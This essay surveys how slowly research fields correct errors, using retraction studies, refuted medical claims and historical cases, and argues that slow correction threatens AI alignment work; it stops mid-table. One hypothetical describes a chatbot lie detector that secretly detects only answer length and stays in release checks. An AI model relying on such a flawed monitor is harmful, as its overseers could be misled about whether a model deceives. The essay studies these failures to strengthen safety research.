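# The speed of scientific error correction and the time available for AI alignment

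## What error correction means and why its speed matters for AI

Scientific error correction is the process by which researchers find mistakes in published work and stop relying on them. Sociologists, historians and statisticians study it mainly to judge how much to trust a field at a given time. It also matters for AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Companies can use this research when they decide whether to train or release a system. The speed of correction matters because a wrong finding can affect those decisions until someone corrects it.

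### What a field can be wrong about

A scientific field can have errors in its papers, claims, methods or theories, and an error at one level does not necessarily spread to the others.

A paper is wrong when its data, images or calculations are faulty. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, an October 2025 audit of laboratory research on a type of bleeding around the brain, identified 243 problematic articles. Some of the claims in those articles may still be true, if other laboratories have found the same thing independently.

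A claim about the world can be false even when the data behind it are good. Allchin's *To Err is Science* discusses the Dutch physician Christiaan Eijkman, who studied the nerve disease beriberi in the 1890s. Eijkman correctly observed that chickens fell ill on a diet of polished rice, but he inferred that the rice contained something poisonous. His colleague Gerrit Grijns later corrected this inference by working out that polishing removed something the birds needed, which turned out to be a vitamin.

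Errors of method do more damage, since one bad habit can spoil hundreds of papers. If psychologists keep adding participants to an experiment and stop as soon as the result reaches statistical significance, they will find effects by chance alone more often than the one time in twenty that the significance test is supposed to allow. A reader cannot tell from any single paper that this has happened. *Scientific Utopia* (Nosek, Spies and Motyl, 2012) lists this habit among the practices that can raise the share of false findings in journals. Many standard safeguards were introduced to fix errors of this kind. *Teaching the Nature of Science through Scientific Errors* (Allchin, 2012) gives experimental controls as an example.

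A theory shapes what researchers look for. Ioannidis's *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (2012) gives the example of phrenology, the doctrine that bumps on the skull reveal character. Franz Joseph Gall conceived it in 1796, dividing the brain into 27 "organs", and it dominated the study of brain and mind in the nineteenth century. Its practitioners measured heads with calipers, but better calipers would not have helped them because the theory had them measuring the wrong thing.

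### From mistake to correction

Scientific errors are corrected in four stages: someone suspects the error (detection), someone shows that the claim is wrong (demonstration), the field agrees (acceptance), and work and decisions change (uptake). The correction lag covers all four stages, from the publication of a wrong claim until the field stops relying on it. For a set of errors, the median lag is the time it takes the field to correct half of them.

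This hypothetical example gives a date for each stage. In March 2027 a university group publishes a lie detector for chatbots, a small program that inspects a language model's internal calculations and flags deceptive answers with 95% accuracy. But the deceptive answers in the group's test set are all longer than the honest ones, and the program has learned to detect only length. In September 2027 a student elsewhere tries it on her own data, finds that it does no better than chance, and starts to suspect it. This is the detection stage, six months after publication. In February 2028 she publishes a rerun with answers of equal length, in which accuracy drops to 52%, so demonstration comes at eleven months. The original group replies that her model was too small to count. Two more teams repeat the test on larger models, and acceptance comes at twenty-five months, in April 2029, when hardly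 anyone in the area still defends the detector. Meanwhile, two companies have built it into the checks they run before each release, and the engineers who maintain those checks have not followed the dispute. The second company to remove the detector does so in December 2029. The correction lag is therefore thirty-three months, although the student had demonstrated the error after eleven.

Correction can stall at any of these points. In the brain-bleeding audit, 231 of the 243 problematic articles had not reached detection. Nobody had publicly flagged them before the investigators looked, though some were more than a decade old. The investigators also examined 55 articles that journals had already corrected and still found image problems in nine, so a formal correction does not guarantee that the record is right.

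Errors are easiest to correct before publication. Motyl and Nosek tested 1,979 people on matching shades of gray and found that political moderates did better than extremists on the left and right (p = .01, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in a hundred). The result suggested a catchy conclusion, that extremists literally see in black and white. Before submitting it, they repeated the study with 1,300 people, enough for a 99.5% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, and found no significant effect (p = .59). They did not treat this as proof that the effect was false, but they did not publish the original result, so no other laboratory had to unlearn it. Nosek and colleagues admit that the rerun hurt them professionally, and that they did it partly because their online laboratory made data collection unusually cheap. They argue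 that a false result is hard to remove from the literature once published, because journals reward novelty and few people gain anything by checking.

### The belief that science corrects itself

The traditional view is that science corrects itself, so error correction doesn't need to be managed. Ioannidis credits the idea to the sociologist Robert Merton. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942) described four norms that bind scientists. They judge claims by impersonal criteria, regardless of who makes them. They treat findings as common property, which rules out secrecy. They answer to their peers, so honesty is in their interest whatever their private motives. And they withhold belief until they have examined the evidence, a norm Merton called organized skepticism. He argued that because others can check their results, scientists work under "rigorous policing" by fellow experts,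 and spurious claims have little effect. He thought this policing could explain the virtual absence of fraud, although undetected fraud would give the same impression.

Merton said little about how long correction takes. In a footnote about Soviet attempts to make science national, which he added to the essay some years later, he wrote that universal standards settle competing claims "sooner or later". Ioannidis used the same three words when he summed up the self-correction principle in 2012. The phrase doesn't help anyone who has a deadline, though it may satisfy someone who only wants to know the eventual outcome.

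Ioannidis's own argument is that correction need not happen by default. Even if science tends toward the truth in the very long run, a field's credibility (the share of its findings that are correct) can fall for long stretches on the way. He adds that nobody has adequate evidence on how long one must wait to have a 90% chance of seeing an improvement. The usual instrument of correction is replication, in which researchers repeat a study to see whether the result holds, and an error that nobody tries to replicate can simply stay. He sorts claimed discoveries by whether they are true and by what happened when someone checked, with rough shares for psychology:

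| | Replication gives the right answer | Replication gives the wrong answer | No replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery is true | Optimal: 1% or less | False nonreplication: far below 1% | Unconfirmed genuine discovery: 43% |
| Discovery is false | Self-correcting: 1% or less | Perpetuated fallacy: 2% | Unchallenged fallacy: 53% |

The traditional picture of science at work occupies one cell, with at most one finding in a hundred.

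The shares come from a count by Makel and colleagues and a calculation by Pashler and Harris. Makel and colleagues searched the 100 most-cited psychology journals back to 1900 and classed 1.07% of the papers as replications. Fewer than half of those replications came from entirely different investigators. Pashler and Harris assume 1,000 possible effects, of which 100 are real. If a typical study has a 35% chance of detecting a real effect, researchers will find 35 of them. If they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, the 900 unreal effects will yield 45 false positives. That makes 45 of the 80 positive results, or 56%, false.

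Only the first of these is a measurement, and it is crude because it relies on a word search. The second depends on a guess that one in ten tested effects is real. Ioannidis says unchallenged fallacies might make up 30% to 95% of findings, depending on the subfield. His figures also describe psychology in 2012, and he expects credibility to rise in some fields and fall in others.

Aeroplanes that fly and computers that work show that some scientific results are correct, but not how many are wrong. Ioannidis therefore calls working technology a very weak argument that science is getting things right, because if wrong results multiply faster than right ones, credibility falls even as technology improves. His arithmetic is sound, but the argument keeps some force wherever a machine visibly fails when the science behind it is mistaken. Engineers in such fields get plenty of feedback, meaning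 evidence from the world about whether a claim is right. Where feedback is scarce, correction depends on researchers choosing to check each other, and they often have stronger incentives to do other work. Gelman (2014) quotes the psychologist Alex Holcombe's complaint that self-correction has suffered as publication has sped up, because studies that confirm or correct earlier discoveries became a losing proposition in the competition for prestigious journals. Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021), in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, likewise judge that correction is less efficient in practice than one might naively suppose.

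### Alignment research and its deadline

Most sciences have no deadline for correcting their errors, but alignment research may have one, because AI systems are becoming more capable while the research is going on. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, such as doing most research work without human help. The best timelines are probability distributions (for example, a 10% chance by one year and 50% by a later one), because forecasters disagree widely and a single date hides that.

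A timeline matters because it helps to set a deadline, the last date on which correcting an error in alignment research can still change what is built or deployed. The deadline can fall after a system goes on sale if the developer can still withdraw it, because a late correction then does some good. The deadline has passed once the system has done lasting harm or nobody can withdraw it.

This worry applies only to load-bearing errors, which are mistakes on which a decision to train, deploy or trust an AI system depends. The mistake about the invented lie detector is load-bearing if a company releases a model because the detector found nothing, but not if the company would have made the same decision without it.

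An error is still in force at the deadline if its publication date plus its correction lag falls after the deadline. Suppose the company using the detector faces an irrevocable decision in June 2028. By then the student's demonstration has been in print for four months, but its acceptance is still ten months away and the company is still running the check. Detecting an error before the deadline, or even proving it, is therefore not enough. The condition also makes recent errors the most dangerous, because an error published in the final year must be corrected within months, whereas one published ten years before the deadline leaves time for a slow correction.

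### The argument in numbered steps

The case for worrying about all this has four premises and a conclusion. Each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. Research fields correct their errors slowly. The evidence is historical and statistical: the dates on which journals published and retracted papers, the citations that refuted claims go on collecting, the histories of abandoned theories. Measured lags run from weeks to decades, so much depends on which fields alignment research resembles.

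2. Alignment research will contain load-bearing errors. One source of evidence is the field's own record of mistakes. Another is reasoning about the work itself. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that researchers have to measure stand-ins for safety, such as honesty tests, because nobody can safely put a dangerous system where it could do serious harm and watch. The forum essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* adds a worry about errors that stay out of sight, with the example of a manager who wants fewer error messages and ends up with software that fails silently.

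3. The deadline may arrive before the correction does. Testing this means setting the distribution of lags against the distribution of timelines and calculating how much error would be left. Both inputs are uncertain, and the answer can only be a probability.

4. An error still in place at the deadline may be irreversible. No frequency data can settle this, since it concerns systems more capable than any whose failures people have so far had to undo. What bears on it is argument about how such systems would behave, together with evidence from present ones on whether developers notice failures in time and can reverse them. Bowkis and colleagues think that an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead to a catastrophic deployment before anyone catches the mistake. A 2025 proposal on the Alignment Science Blog of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, takes the more hopeful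 line that trial and error could be adequate for early systems of human-level generality. It also concedes a weakness: using the same tests many times creates selection pressure that undermines them.

5. Therefore people must deliberately speed up correction. The relevant evidence is whether particular measures shorten the lag, by how much and at what price. Red-teaming, which means assigning people to find the faults in a system, a claim or a safety argument, is one such measure. The conclusion also needs more than the four premises supply, because developers could instead postpone the decision, or rest it on fewer doubtful findings. Haste has its own risk too: a hurried check can discredit a true result, the outcome Ioannidis calls false nonreplication. He asks for experimental tests of proposed reforms before anyone relies on them, since some could leave science less credible than it was.

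## How long wrong papers and refuted claims have lasted

Whether research fields correct their errors slowly depends on how one measures the lag. Some researchers measure the time until a journal withdraws a paper, others look at whether scientists still defend a claim, and one group timed how long bad citations stay on Wikipedia. These measurements cover different stages of correction, so lags of six weeks and twenty years can both be accurate.

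### From publication to retraction

A retraction is a formal notice from a journal or publisher that readers should no longer rely on a paper. The time from publication to retraction is the easiest lag to measure, because both dates are on record. It includes the time taken to detect the error, demonstrate it, and get the publisher to act. It doesn't show whether the field has accepted the correction or anyone has changed their work.

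Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, measured the time from publication to retraction for 46,087 papers retracted between 1997 and early 2026, using Retraction Watch, a public database of withdrawn papers. The median ranged from 41 days at IEEE, an engineering society, to 1,568 days (4.3 years) at PLoS, an open-access publisher. Elsevier, the largest of the ten by output, had a median of 558 days, but its slowest retraction took 16,950 days, or more than 46 years.

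The fastest publishers mostly got their figures by retracting papers in bulk. The computing society ACM has a median of 189 days, and at least half of its retractions took exactly that long, because it withdrew 347 of its 354 retracted papers in a single quarter of 2021, after a breach of peer review at two conferences. IEEE's retractions are also almost all conference papers. The most common reason it gives is misconduct (44%), and the third, plagiarism, accounts for only 2%, so hardly any of its notices cite unreliable results. Thousands of the notices give little or no explanation, however, so they are weak evidence of why the papers were retracted. At PLoS the leading reasons are concerns about data, duplicated images and doubtful results, which someone usually has to investigate one paper at a time. The PLoS figure is therefore probably a better guide than IEEE's to how long it takes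 to establish that a finding is wrong.

Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, studied 2,047 retracted papers from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and found an average lag of 32.9 months between publication and retraction. The average was 46.8 months for papers retracted for fabricated or falsified data and 26.0 months for those retracted for scientific error. A few very slow retractions raise these averages above the typical lag. Steen and colleagues estimate that journals retract half of the papers that need it within 20 months, and 83% within five years. But that estimate assumes that journals retract every such paper within 200 months of publication, so it leaves out papers that are never retracted.

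Retraction can come long after critics first detect a problem, as it did for the Japanese anesthesiologist Yoshitaka Fujii. In 2000, critics pointed out that the side effects in his drug trials varied far less than real data should. When Steen and colleagues searched PubMed in May 2012, journals had not yet retracted his papers. By then another researcher had examined 168 of his trials and found patterns that chance could hardly produce. Fujii maintained his innocence. Oppenlaender now counts 98 retractions under his name. The time to retraction does not account for readers who saw the first warning and could have stopped relying on his work twelve years before the journals acted.

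*Retractions in Rheumatology* (Vettori and Iudici, 2026) also found that honest errors come out faster than misconduct, though by a smaller margin. The study examined 381 retracted papers on arthritis and related diseases. The median lag before retraction was 13 months for data errors without misconduct and 18 months for misconduct, and both medians were the same in a comparison group of 15,308 retracted papers from the rest of medicine. The slowest quarter of the rheumatology retractions took about as long in both categories, at least 47 months for honest errors and 46 months for misconduct.

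### Claims that outlived the trials against them

Most false claims never lead to a retraction. A careful study can reach a wrong conclusion, and the journal has no reason to withdraw the paper when better evidence appears. Measuring how long such a claim lasts requires reading the later papers that discuss it.

Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007), in *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, examined three medical claims that later studies had contradicted. Their main case was vitamin E. Two studies published in 1993 had followed large groups of men and women and found about 40% fewer heart attacks and similar events among those who took the vitamin. These studies were observational because participants chose whether to take it, and people who take vitamins may be healthier for other reasons. Randomized trials avoid this problem by assigning treatment by chance. One such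 trial, of 2,002 patients, supported vitamin E in 1996. In January 2000 a trial called HOPE found no benefit. The relative risk was 1.05, where 1 means no effect, and the data were compatible with values from 0.95 to 1.16. In late 2004 a pooled analysis of the trials linked high doses to a slightly higher risk of death.

Tatsioni and colleagues sampled articles that cited either of the 1993 studies in three years: 1997 (before HOPE), 2001 (just after it) and 2005 (well after it). Two investigators independently rated each article as favorable to vitamin E, unfavorable, or equivocal, and a third settled disagreements. In 1997, 77% of the articles with a relevant stance were favorable. The share fell to 57% in 2001 and 50% in 2005, while the unfavorable share rose from 2% to 34%. They then checked two other claims in a single year each, with similar results:

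| Claim | Main paper | Refuting trials | Year checked | Citing articles still favorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin E prevents heart disease | 1993 | 2000 | 2005 | 28 of 56 (50%) |
| Beta-carotene prevents cancer | 1981 | 1994–1996 | 2006 | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |
| Estrogen prevents dementia | 1996 | 2004 | 2006 | 29 of 47 (61.7%) |

This study measures how long acceptance took, and to some extent uptake. Two years after the main estrogen trial, the hormone's defenders in its sample mostly argued back, saying that the women in the trial were too old or that it had used the wrong form of the hormone. Some of those objections may have been sound. A decade after the beta-carotene trials, there was almost no argument left. Nine of the ten favorable articles didn't mention the contradicting trials. Seven of these nine reported experiments on animals or human tissue, and their authors may never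 have come across the clinical evidence.

For vitamin E, the odds of a favorable stance were about twenty times lower in articles that also cited the refutation, HOPE, than in articles from 1997. Articles that didn't cite HOPE showed no clear change. Articles in general medical journals were also much less likely to be favorable than those in specialist journals. Doctors who read the trials accepted the refutation quickly, while specialists in antioxidant biology accepted it slowly or not at all.

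The 50% figure probably overstates support for vitamin E among medical scientists as a whole. Tatsioni and colleagues say their sample probably has too many defenders, because an author who cites the 1993 studies is more likely than others to be defending them. When they sampled 29 articles from 2005 that cited HOPE instead, only 21% were favorable, though fewer than half (41%) were clearly unfavorable.

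The percentages don't show that the number of favorable articles also fell. Tatsioni and colleagues took every third citing article from 1997, every second one from 2001 and all of them from 2005. Scaling up their counts gives roughly 123 favorable articles in 1997, 64 in 2001 and 28 in 2005. The number fell by about three quarters in eight years, even though half of the remaining citations were favorable. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, since most papers are cited less as they age. But by 2006 citations to the two vitamin E studies had fallen to 20% of their 1997 level, compared with 55% for everything the same journal published in 1993.

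By the time the study came out in 2007, practice guidelines did not recommend vitamin E supplements, and none recommended beta-carotene. Guidelines are a better place than the specialist literature to look for errors that decisions depend on, and they already reflected the correction.

### What changes after a refutation or a retraction

In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, von Hippel (2022) tracked citations of 98 psychology articles from 2008 that other researchers tried to replicate, with the results published in 2015. A failed replication reduced citations of the original by only 5% to 9% relative to a successful one, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the original studies also cited the replication. Most citing authors seem either not to have known about the replication or not to have thought it worth mentioning.

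*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) offers a somewhat more hopeful estimate. Across 228 psychology studies that failed to replicate, citations declined by an average of 14% over 14 years, and the decline grew over time. Both this result and von Hippel's are compatible with a modest effect that his sample of 98 articles was too small to detect. Even the larger estimate leaves 86% of the citations in place. Citations are a crude measure of belief, because an author can cite a study to criticize it. But few authors cited the replications in von Hippel's sample, so criticism is unlikely to explain many of the remaining citations.

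Authors also miss retractions, which are a much stronger signal than failed replications. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, found 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a retracted paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction. However, three quarters of the retracted papers in the study were cited six times or fewer after the retraction year. Publicity also helps. Hsiao and Schneider report earlier findings on the 1998 paper that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, which its journal retracted partly in 2004 and fully in 2010. The share of citations that acknowledged the partial or full retraction rose from 38% in 2005 to 2010 to 72% in 2011 to 2018.

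Errors can take years to correct even where anyone can correct them at any time. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traced 1,181 citations of retracted papers through the edit histories of English Wikipedia. About 72% needed repair because editors had added them either before the retraction or afterwards without a warning. These citations went uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years. This period is counted from when a paper was both retracted and cited on the page, so it excludes the time taken to retract the paper.

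Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only if an editor removed it or put a warning in the main text. An automated notice in the reference list did not count, and the lag would be shorter under a looser definition. Editors corrected citations sooner when a bot had flagged them. They took longer when the cited paper had many academic citations, possibly because they hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative.

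The same data give a rough idea of the whole lag for papers prominent enough to be cited on Wikipedia. Their median time from publication to retraction was 1,927 days, or 5.3 years, and adding the 3.7 years on Wikipedia gives about nine years. This sum is only an indication, because medians don't strictly add and some editors cited the papers only after retraction. Still, it is several times longer than the 13 to 20 months one would infer from the retraction studies.

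### Errors that never enter the data

All these lags come from errors that somebody found. An unnoticed error has no end date, so it can't be counted in a median, however old it is. A study of retraction times in brain-bleeding research would have missed nearly all of the problematic articles in the audit described earlier.

One way around this is to choose the claims before knowing what became of them. Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, listed every clinical study from 1990 to 2003 in leading journals that had more than 1,000 citations, and found 45 which claimed that a treatment worked. Later research contradicted seven of these claims, found a much weaker or more limited effect for another seven, and supported twenty. The remaining eleven, about a quarter, had never been tested by a comparable or better study, even though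 these were among the most famous results in medicine. Any false claims among the eleven were still uncorrected, so no lag study would count them.

Retraction data also mostly cover misconduct. In rheumatology, 75% of retractions involved misconduct and only 15% were for data errors without it. In the PubMed sample, scientific error accounted for about one retraction in five. An honest mistake in alignment research, like the one in the hypothetical lie detector, is far more likely to end in a failed replication than in a retraction. It isn't clear whether the average time to retraction is too long or too short an estimate for such mistakes. Fraud takes longer to retract than error, so excluding it would shorten the average. But journals may retract only the most clear-cut honest errors, such as a mislabeled sample, and leave the subtle ones in print.

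### Why recent papers look fast

*Retractions in cancer research* (Bozzo, Bali and colleagues, 2017) covers 571 retracted cancer papers, grouped by date of publication. The average time to retraction was almost 24 years for the 38 papers published before 1995, 7.3 years for the 95 from 1995 to 2004, and 2.3 years for the 436 from 2005 to 2014. The paper describes this as a trend towards significantly shorter intervals, but it would be a mistake to conclude that science is correcting itself faster than it used to.

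But they searched the databases on August 23, 2015. By then, a paper published in January 2005 could have a lag of at most ten years and seven months, and one published in January 2014 at most nineteen months. The search could not include any later retractions of these papers, a limitation statisticians call censoring.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 100 bad papers appear every January, and that journals always retract half of them after two years and the other half after twelve, so the true average lag is always seven years. A search in August 2015 would find only the two-year retractions among papers from 2005 to 2014, giving an average lag of 2.0 years. Among papers from 1995 to 2004, it would find all 500 fast retractions and 450 of the 500 slow ones, giving an average of (500 × 2 + 450 × 12) ÷ 950, or 6.7 years. Although the journals in this example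 never get faster, these averages are close to the 7.3 and 2.3 years that Bozzo and colleagues found for the earlier and later papers.

Cancer journals may still have gotten faster, but we can't tell from the averages whether the lag changed. Journals' behavior did change, because the example predicts about half as many retractions for the later decade as for the earlier one, whereas the real data have more than four times as many.

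The average of almost 24 years for papers from before 1995 probably overstates how long errors lasted, because retraction was rare until recently. The earliest paper that PubMed lists as retracted appeared in 1973 and was retracted in 1977. If researchers quietly stopped believing a wrong cancer paper in 1965, that quick correction left no retraction to count, and the old papers in the sample are the ones that still seemed worth retracting decades later. Censoring doesn't explain the high average, because a search in 2015 would have caught both the fast and the slow retractions of papers this old. The figure is also surprisingly high given that Steen and colleagues found no lag longer than 304 months, or about 25 years, in the whole of PubMed three years earlier. It should carry little weight because it is based on only 38 papers.

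In the PubMed study, Steen and colleagues found that the average lag fell by about half when they grouped papers by date of publication, from 49.8 months for papers published up to 2002 to 23.8 months for later ones. When they grouped the same papers by date of retraction, the lag rose slightly, from 29.6 months to 33.8. They warn that many recent papers may still be retracted, which would lengthen the recent average. Vettori and Iudici found no significant change in rheumatology, where the median lags were 21, 16 and 17 months in successive periods since 2000.

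Survival analysis is the standard way to account for errors that are still uncorrected when a study ends. Doctors use it to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end. It counts an uncorrected error as having lasted at least until the last day of observation, as Shi and colleagues did for Wikipedia citations that nobody had corrected by October 24, 2024. The method can't account for errors that nobody has identified.

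### Lags by stage, and the case for "often decades"

The table arranges the measurements by the stage of correction they time. For studies that checked at a single date instead of measuring a lag, it shows what had or hadn't changed by then.

| Stage | What was measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and demonstration | Publication of three medical claims to the first major refuting trial | 7, 8 and 13 years | Tatsioni and colleagues |
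| Detection, demonstration and the publisher's decision | Publication to retraction, ten publishers | Medians from 41 days to 4.3 years | Oppenlaender |
| The same, honest error only | Publication to retraction | Median 13 months in rheumatology; mean 26 months in PubMed | Vettori and Iudici; Steen and colleagues |
| The same, misconduct or fraud | Publication to retraction | Median 18 months in rheumatology; mean 47 months in PubMed | Vettori and Iudici; Steen and colleagues |
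| Acceptance | Stance of articles citing the refuted claims | 50% to 62.5% still favorable, 2 to 12 years after the trials | Tatsioni and colleagues |
| Uptake | Citations after a failed replication | 5% to 9% fewer, not significant | von Hippel |
| Uptake | Mentions of retracted papers in biomedicine | 5.4% acknowledge the retraction | Hsiao and Schneider |
| Uptake | Retracted paper cited on Wikipedia to visible repair | Median 3.7 years | Shi and colleagues |

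Scientific errors sometimes last for decades. Beta-carotene still had defenders in print 25 years after the main paper and at least ten years after the trials against it, and a few journals have taken more than 45 years to retract a paper. These cases don't show how often errors last that long.

To show that errors "often" last decades, a study would need a set of errors selected without regard to when, or whether, anyone corrected them, and would have to follow them to the end. None of these studies did that. Among the errors that people found, no median for any single stage reaches ten years, and the rough total for papers cited on Wikipedia is about nine. The cancer figure of almost 24 years can't support the claim either, for the reasons given above. But the short medians don't refute it, because they leave out undetected errors, which could be the majority. For known errors in individual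 papers and claims, "usually years, sometimes decades" fits the evidence better. The stronger case for "often decades" would have to come from the histories of whole theories, which are a different kind of evidence.

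## Why some wrong theories last decades and others weeks

A wrong theory can last much longer than a wrong paper, because more people have to change their minds and more work depends on it. Of six well-known errors, four lasted from eight years to more than fifty. The other two, both in physics, met serious objections within weeks and collapsed in less than a year.

### Where the time went

Biologists took more than thirty years to detect the mistake in the human chromosome count, then only months to demonstrate it and accept the correction. In 1923 the American zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that human cells have 48 chromosomes, after examining thin slices of testicular tissue in which the chromosomes lay crowded together. Other biologists also counted 48. In 1955 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, working in Sweden, used newer methods that spread the chromosomes apart, and counted 46.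 They then learned that another Swedish group had stopped a study of embryonic liver cells that spring, having repeatedly counted 46 and assumed they were missing two. Tjio and Levan published in 1956, and a British team confirmed the new count the same year.

Most scientists' belief that the continents had never moved lasted for decades after it was challenged because decisive evidence against it was slow to arrive. The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener argued in 1912 that the continents had once been joined, citing matching fossils and rocks on both sides of the Atlantic. But his critics correctly objected that the forces he proposed were far too weak to move a continent, and no instrument of his day could measure a drift of a few centimeters a year. The decisive evidence came from the ocean floor. In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed that magnetic stripes beside the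 mid-ocean ridges recorded new crust spreading outward, and by 1966 researchers had magnetic profiles that matched on both sides of a Pacific ridge. Most earth scientists accepted that continents move by the end of the decade.

The theory that certain candidate genes affect the risk of depression lasted sixteen years, mostly because the evidence against it came a little at a time. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that, in a sample of 847 New Zealanders, people with one version of a gene involved in transporting serotonin were more likely to become depressed after stressful events. Many groups then tested this gene and others like it, usually in samples far too small to detect the tiny effects of single genes. A pooled analysis in 2009 found no sign of the interaction with stress, but another in 2011 found evidence for it. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested the 18 most-studied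 candidate genes in samples ranging from 62,138 to 443,264 people and found that, as a group, they were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes.

The critical positivity ratio lasted eight years even though its flaws were easy to see. In 2005 the psychologists Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada claimed that people flourish once they have about 2.9 positive emotions for every negative one. They got the number from the Lorenz equations, which describe convection in fluids, without justification for applying them to emotions. Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014), in *Positive Psychology and Romantic Scientism*, count over 350 scholarly citations of the claim before their critique appeared in 2013. They think anyone with "a modest grasp of mathematics and a little curiosity" should have seen the problem, and they admit they don't know why nobody did. Their possible explanations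 are too much faith in peer review, reluctance to challenge powerful people, or a lack of critical thinking in the field. The journal withdrew the mathematical model in 2013, but in 2014 two commentators still offered a theory of why the dividing line fell at 3.

In September 2011 the OPERA team announced that neutrinos sent from CERN, near Geneva, had reached its detector in Italy about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The team said it could find no error and asked others to look. Within a week two theorists, Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow, argued that neutrinos moving that fast would have lost much of their energy on the way, but OPERA's neutrinos had not. In February 2012 the team reported a badly connected optical cable in its timing system. By June four experiments at the Italian laboratory, including OPERA, had measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light.

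A claim from BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, had a similar history. In March 2014 its team announced a twisting pattern in the oldest light in the universe and attributed it to gravitational waves from the first instant after the Big Bang. Dust in our galaxy can produce the same pattern. The team had estimated the dust partly from a preliminary map that scientists on the European satellite Planck had shown at a conference. By late May other cosmologists had argued that dust might account for the whole signal. Planck's measurements supported them in September, and a joint analysis by the two teams settled the matter in January 2015. Detection took weeks in both physics cases, but full correction took eight to eleven months.

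### Four factors that affect the speed

The table compares the six errors on four factors that might explain the difference. The entries are rough judgments.

| Error | Cost of a decisive test | Groups able to run it | Reward for refuting it | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 chromosomes | Low, once the technique existed | Few until the 1950s, then many | Uncertain, since 48 seemed settled | Very little research |
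| Fixed continents | Very high: surveys of the ocean floor | A few oceanographic institutions | Low at first, high by the 1960s | Decades of geology and many reputations |
| Candidate genes | High, until large genetic databases existed | A few large consortia | Modest | A whole literature, with its grants and careers |
| Positivity ratio | Almost nothing | Thousands of people | Low within the field | Popular books, lectures and training |
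| OPERA neutrinos | High, but the equipment was already running | Several | High | Almost nothing yet |
| BICEP2 signal | High, but Planck already had the data | Several | High | Many new theory papers, few careers |

The cost of testing a wrong theory explains less about how long it lasts than one might expect. The positivity ratio was the cheapest of the six to test, since a mathematician needed only to read the paper, yet it outlasted both physics claims by more than seven years. Testing OPERA and BICEP2 required equipment worth many millions, but other groups had already built it for their own purposes. The relevant cost is the extra cost to someone already able to run the test.

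The number of groups able to run a test matters only if some of them have a reason to. Thousands of physicists could have refuted the positivity ratio, but few physicists read psychology journals. Nick Brown, who started the critique, was a part-time master's student in psychology with little to lose, and he wrote to the physicist Alan Sokal for help. A claim that neutrinos travel faster than light gets the attention of every competent group at once. Physicists also had strong reasons to think it false before anyone tested it, and the physicists who reported the result were looking for the mistake themselves.

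Dependence on a claim can slow its correction or speed it up. When careers rest on a claim, the people who know most about it have reasons to defend it. But when later work relies on it and visibly fails, the failure is a warning that the claim may be wrong. Almost no experiments failed because of the mistaken belief that humans have 48 chromosomes rather than 46, so the error could persist. The exact number became important once geneticists began examining patients' chromosomes. By 1959 French researchers had traced Down syndrome to a single extra chromosome, and a count that was off by two could hardly have survived that kind of work.

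Famous cases are a biased sample. People retell the chromosome story because experts miscounted for so long, and the OPERA story because the claim was so startling. An ordinary error that took four years to correct has no such appeal. Like the retraction data, the sample leaves out errors that nobody has found. Popular accounts can also be unreliable. Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* examines the first ten names on a viral list of ridiculed scientists who turned out to be right, and finds the list's claims not very impressive.

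Six cases are also too few to show how much each of the four factors contributes, because the factors vary together. Both fast cases, for example, come from experimental physics, with large teams, heavy publicity and a strong theory to test the result against. The cases can still refute a simple rule, such as "cheap tests bring quick corrections".

### How a false claim becomes an accepted fact

Mathematical models avoid the bias toward famous cases, although they simplify a great deal. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2018), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, model how a field comes to accept or reject a single claim. They call acceptance "canonization": the point at which researchers take a claim for granted and journals lose interest in further tests of it. The process runs like this:

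1. The field begins with some degree of belief that the claim is true.
2. Researchers test it. If the claim is false, a test still comes out positive with probability α, the false positive rate. If the claim is true, a test misses it with probability β.
3. Journals publish every positive result, but a negative result appears only with probability ρ.
4. Readers update their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. They don't know about the missing negatives, so they treat the published results as if they were all the results. A positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by (1 − β)/α, and a negative one multiplies them by β/(1 − α).
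5. Testing goes on until belief passes an upper limit, where the field accepts the claim as fact, or a lower one, where it rejects the claim.

One of their examples is a false claim with α = 0.2, β = 0.4 and ρ = 0.1 that the field initially gives a 10% chance of being true. Each published positive result triples the field's odds that the claim is true (0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3), and each published negative result halves them (0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5).

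Suppose that researchers run 25 experiments and get exactly the average result. Since the claim is false, 20 experiments come out negative and five positive. All five positives appear in print, but only two of the negatives do. Readers therefore see seven papers, and their belief might move as follows:

| Published result | Odds that the claim is true | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
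| Positive | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Negative | 1 to 6 | 14% |
| Positive | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Positive | 3 to 2 | 60% |
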